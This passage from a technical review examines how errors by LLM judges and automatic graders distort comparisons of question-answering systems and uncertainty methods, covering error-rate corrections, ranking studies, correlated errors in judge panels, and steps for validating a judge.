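The judge's J was only 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's. Dividing by a small J magnifies any mismatch in the error rates, so the shared correction more than doubled the mistake. PPI++ got the direction right but overshot. These low J values make this an extreme case, since the correct-or-incorrect judge in the EVOUNA regrading had a J of about 0.78.

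The problem was harder to spot on the mathematics questions, where the interval for the difference in J included zero. A researcher could have thought it safe to use the same error rates for both models, but that correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero, when the true difference was +0.3.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues prefer the Rogan–Gladen estimator because it stays valid when the labelled sample has a different share of correct answers from the test, whereas PPI++ can become biased. That advantage depends on the judge's error rates being the same for every system, and the results on verbose and hedged answers show that they often aren't. Labelling a random sample of each system's own test answers avoids both problems, but it costs more. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) proposes building the judge's error rates into the estimate, with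 a method that can let them vary between groups of answers, such as short and long ones.

### How well judges rank systems

*JuStRank* (Gera, Boni and colleagues, 2024) directly tested how well judges rank systems. Its 48 judges were ten LLMs, each used with four prompt formats, and eight reward models, which are trained to score responses. Each judge scored 63 systems' responses to 500 instructions. The study then compared each judge's ranking of the systems with one from Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two responses.

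The best judge's ranking had a Kendall correlation of 0.83 with the human ranking. Judges that were better at choosing between individual responses were not always better at ranking systems, because a ranking also depends on which systems the mistakes affect. Most judges overrated the model Athene-70B, and many ranked it first. GPT-4-0613 was 27th in the human ranking, but its median rank among the judges was 38th. The more a judge's bias varied from system to system, the worse its ranking tended to be (correlation −0.56).

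Some judges also exaggerated the differences between systems. If people preferred one system 80% of the time, Llama 3.1 405B tended to prefer it more than 90% of the time. This did not harm the rankings, and judges that exaggerated more tended to rank systems better.

Han and Kim repeated this kind of test with newer judges, nine systems and 4,000 pairs of responses that people had voted on.

| Judge | Kappa with human votes | Kendall correlation with human ranking |
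|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 0.89 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 0.89 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 0.67 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 0.67 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 0.17 |

Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5 often disagreed with individual votes but ranked the systems almost as people did, so most of their disagreements cancelled out. With nine systems, the difference between 0.89 and 0.67 is the order of four pairs of systems.

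More verdicts helped only some judges. On 23 pairs of systems where humans clearly preferred one system, Haiku and Flash-Lite needed no more than 25 verdicts to match the human choice reliably on 22. Even with 100 verdicts, GPT-6 Luna did not reliably match it on 16 of the pairs.

Both studies measure preference, and people's preferences can reasonably depend on style. The studies' correlations therefore don't show how well judges given reference answers rank systems by accuracy.

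### Comparing measures of confidence

Graders also affect research on uncertainty, which looks for methods for detecting when a model's answer is likely to be wrong. Researchers usually compare these methods by AUROC, which here measures how well confidence separates the answers the grader marks correct from those it marks wrong.

*Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) compared eight methods of estimating a model's uncertainty, using seven graders, four datasets and four models. The ranking of the methods changed with the grader, partly because of answer length. One common method multiplies the model's probabilities for each token. If every token has a probability of 0.9, an answer of three tokens gets 0.73 and an answer of ten tokens gets 0.35. The method therefore assigns lower confidence to longer answers, and word-overlap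 scores such as ROUGE-L also mark them down. Because both penalize length, part of the method's apparent ability to detect errors comes from its sensitivity to length.

As a check, the researchers used answer length as a measure of uncertainty. It did about as well as real uncertainty measures under the word-overlap and embedding graders, but came last under LLM judges. On 450 human-labelled answers, LLM judges also agreed most closely with the labels and were the least biased by length.

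Random grading errors would be less harmful because they pull every AUROC towards 0.5, the value for guessing, without favouring any method. Errors that are correlated with the confidence scores can favour some methods over others. Hedging could have the same effect as length. Some LLM judges reject correct answers that express doubt, so a method that estimates confidence from an answer's wording could look better than it is. Santilli and colleagues mention vocabulary and writing style as possible sources of such bias but did not test them.

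*A Tale of Two Error Categories* (Ilia and Aziz, 2026) examined which uncertainty methods are hurt most by grading errors. Four models answered 100 TriviaQA and 200 AmbigQA questions, and a person labelled every answer. The researchers ranked seven uncertainty methods by AUROC, first using the human labels and then using many automatic graders. They classified the graders by F1, which combines precision and recall in accepting answers: good above 0.7, medium from 0.3 to 0.7, and bad below 0.3. The table gives average ranks for four cases.

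| Answers | Uncertainty method | Rank, human labels | Good graders | Medium graders | Bad graders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, TriviaQA | Model states its confidence | 1 | 2.3 | 4.3 | 4.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, TriviaQA | Agreement with other sampled answers | 1 | 1.5 | 6.0 | 6.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, TriviaQA | Entropy (spread of possible answers) | 7 | 6.0 | 3.3 | 1.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, unambiguous AmbigQA | Answer probability, adjusted for length | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.2 |

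The best methods usually lost the most AUROC, although the last row shows an exception. The method in the first row had an AUROC of 0.92 under human labels, which fell by 0.11 on average even with good graders. Random errors would also cause some of this loss, because they pull AUROC towards 0.5 and a high AUROC has further to fall. Random errors alone would not explain why bad graders moved the worst method for Qwen's answers almost to the top of the ranking.

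A grader's F1 only roughly predicted how well it reproduced the human ranking of methods, and even graders with an F1 of 0.8 to 0.9 differed in this. F1 doesn't show whether a grader's mistakes come mainly from being too strict or too lenient, or whether they fall on answers with high or low confidence. Both affect the comparison of methods, as they did with Brier scores.

These mistakes can affect what users see. In the pilot study of *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, exact-match labels led to the wrong confidence rules. The researchers simulated a system that answers only if its confidence is at least 0.8. For every 100 answers, the system withheld 57.4 more correct ones with these rules than with the raw probabilities, but only 7.8 more wrong ones.

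The same researchers tested whether it matters which answers a judge misgrades, as well as how many. An LLM judge using a five-point scale had led to the wrong choice on Qwen's TriviaQA answers. When the researchers shuffled its errors among answers with the same dataset, system and human label, the wrong choice remained in only 8.2% of shuffles.

### Panels of judges

A panel takes a majority vote among several judges. If three judges each reject 20% of B's correct answers independently, the majority rejects 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³, or 10.4%. But if all three reject the same 15%, perhaps because the references omit those answers, and their other errors are independent, the majority rejects about 16%. Adding judges can't bring this below 15%. At 15%, B would score 64.5%, still behind A's 67.4%.

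Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much judges' errors overlap. Nine models from seven families decided whether one sentence follows from another, and the majority of 100 human labels per item served as the standard. Kohli converted the average correlation between the judges' errors, *r*, into an equivalent number of independent judges:

effective judges = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

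Nine judges with a correlation of *r* = 0.391 are equivalent to about 2.18 independent judges. Adding judges with the same correlation could not raise this number above 1/*r*, or about 2.6. The panel was right on 72.0% of items and its best member on 71.8%. On two other datasets, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points.

Kohli argues that this only seems to contradict a 2024 proposal by Verga and colleagues, who found that panels of smaller models did better than one large judge. A panel can beat its average member without beating its best one, so it is most useful when a researcher has no labels to show which judge is best. Han and Kim found the same pattern in rankings, where the majority vote of their five judges had a correlation of 0.78 with the human ranking, below the 0.89 of the two best judges.

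Judges from different companies don't necessarily make independent errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on choosing the better of two responses. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, which makes the three equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. A mixed panel of six leading models and five small open-weight ones was equivalent to 3.8. It was still less accurate than the original three on one dataset (91.5% against 93.3%), though more accurate on another (71.3% against 68.0%).

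Counting every judge's vote as separate evidence also makes results look too certain. Hossain and colleagues repeatedly drew 100 response pairs, each with votes from ten judges. Treating the 1,000 votes as independent gave a significant result in 79% of the draws, compared with 52% when each pair counted once.

Some panels add judges only when the first two disagree. CLEV, for example, uses a third judge to break ties. This saves money but leaves any mistake that the first two judges share unreviewed.

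### Checking a judge before relying on it

These results support the following steps for anyone comparing question answering systems with an LLM judge.

1. **Label a random sample from every system.** Labels from one system don't show how the judge treats another system's style. The researcher should also decide whether "correct" means true or in agreement with the reference.

2. **Report strict and lenient errors separately for each system.** Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, shows why reliability statistics computed without human labels or another trusted standard are no substitute. One such statistic was 0.522 for Claude Haiku 4.5's verdicts on short science answers and 0.523 for verdicts with no errors at all. The error rates were more informative: the judge accepted 10.4% of the points that were missing from an answer and rejected 0.1% of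 those that were present. If several labelled answers reply to the same question, the intervals should treat them as a group.

3. **Compare the gap in scores with the gap in error rates.** For systems with about 75% accuracy, a 15-point difference in strict error shifts the comparison by about 11 points. A smaller lead could come entirely from the judge. The researcher should then correct each system's score separately or make a weaker claim.

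4. **Repeat the actual decision with the human labels.** If the aim is to choose an uncertainty method, the researcher should rank the methods on the labelled sample under both sets of labels. Ilia and Aziz found that researchers seldom check their graders at all. Of 61 papers on uncertainty that used automatic graders, 14 compared them with human judgments.

5. **Don't treat consistency as accuracy.** Norman and colleagues found two judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen 3 8B, that almost always repeated their own verdicts but strongly favoured responses in one position. Agreement between judges can mislead too. In Han and Kim's study, Haiku and Flash-Lite reached the same conclusion on all 23 pairs of systems, including the one they both got wrong.

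6. **Check again when the benchmark, judge or answer style changes.** In the tests by Norman and colleagues, Llama 3.3 70B ranked 5th of 21 judges on one benchmark and 20th on another.
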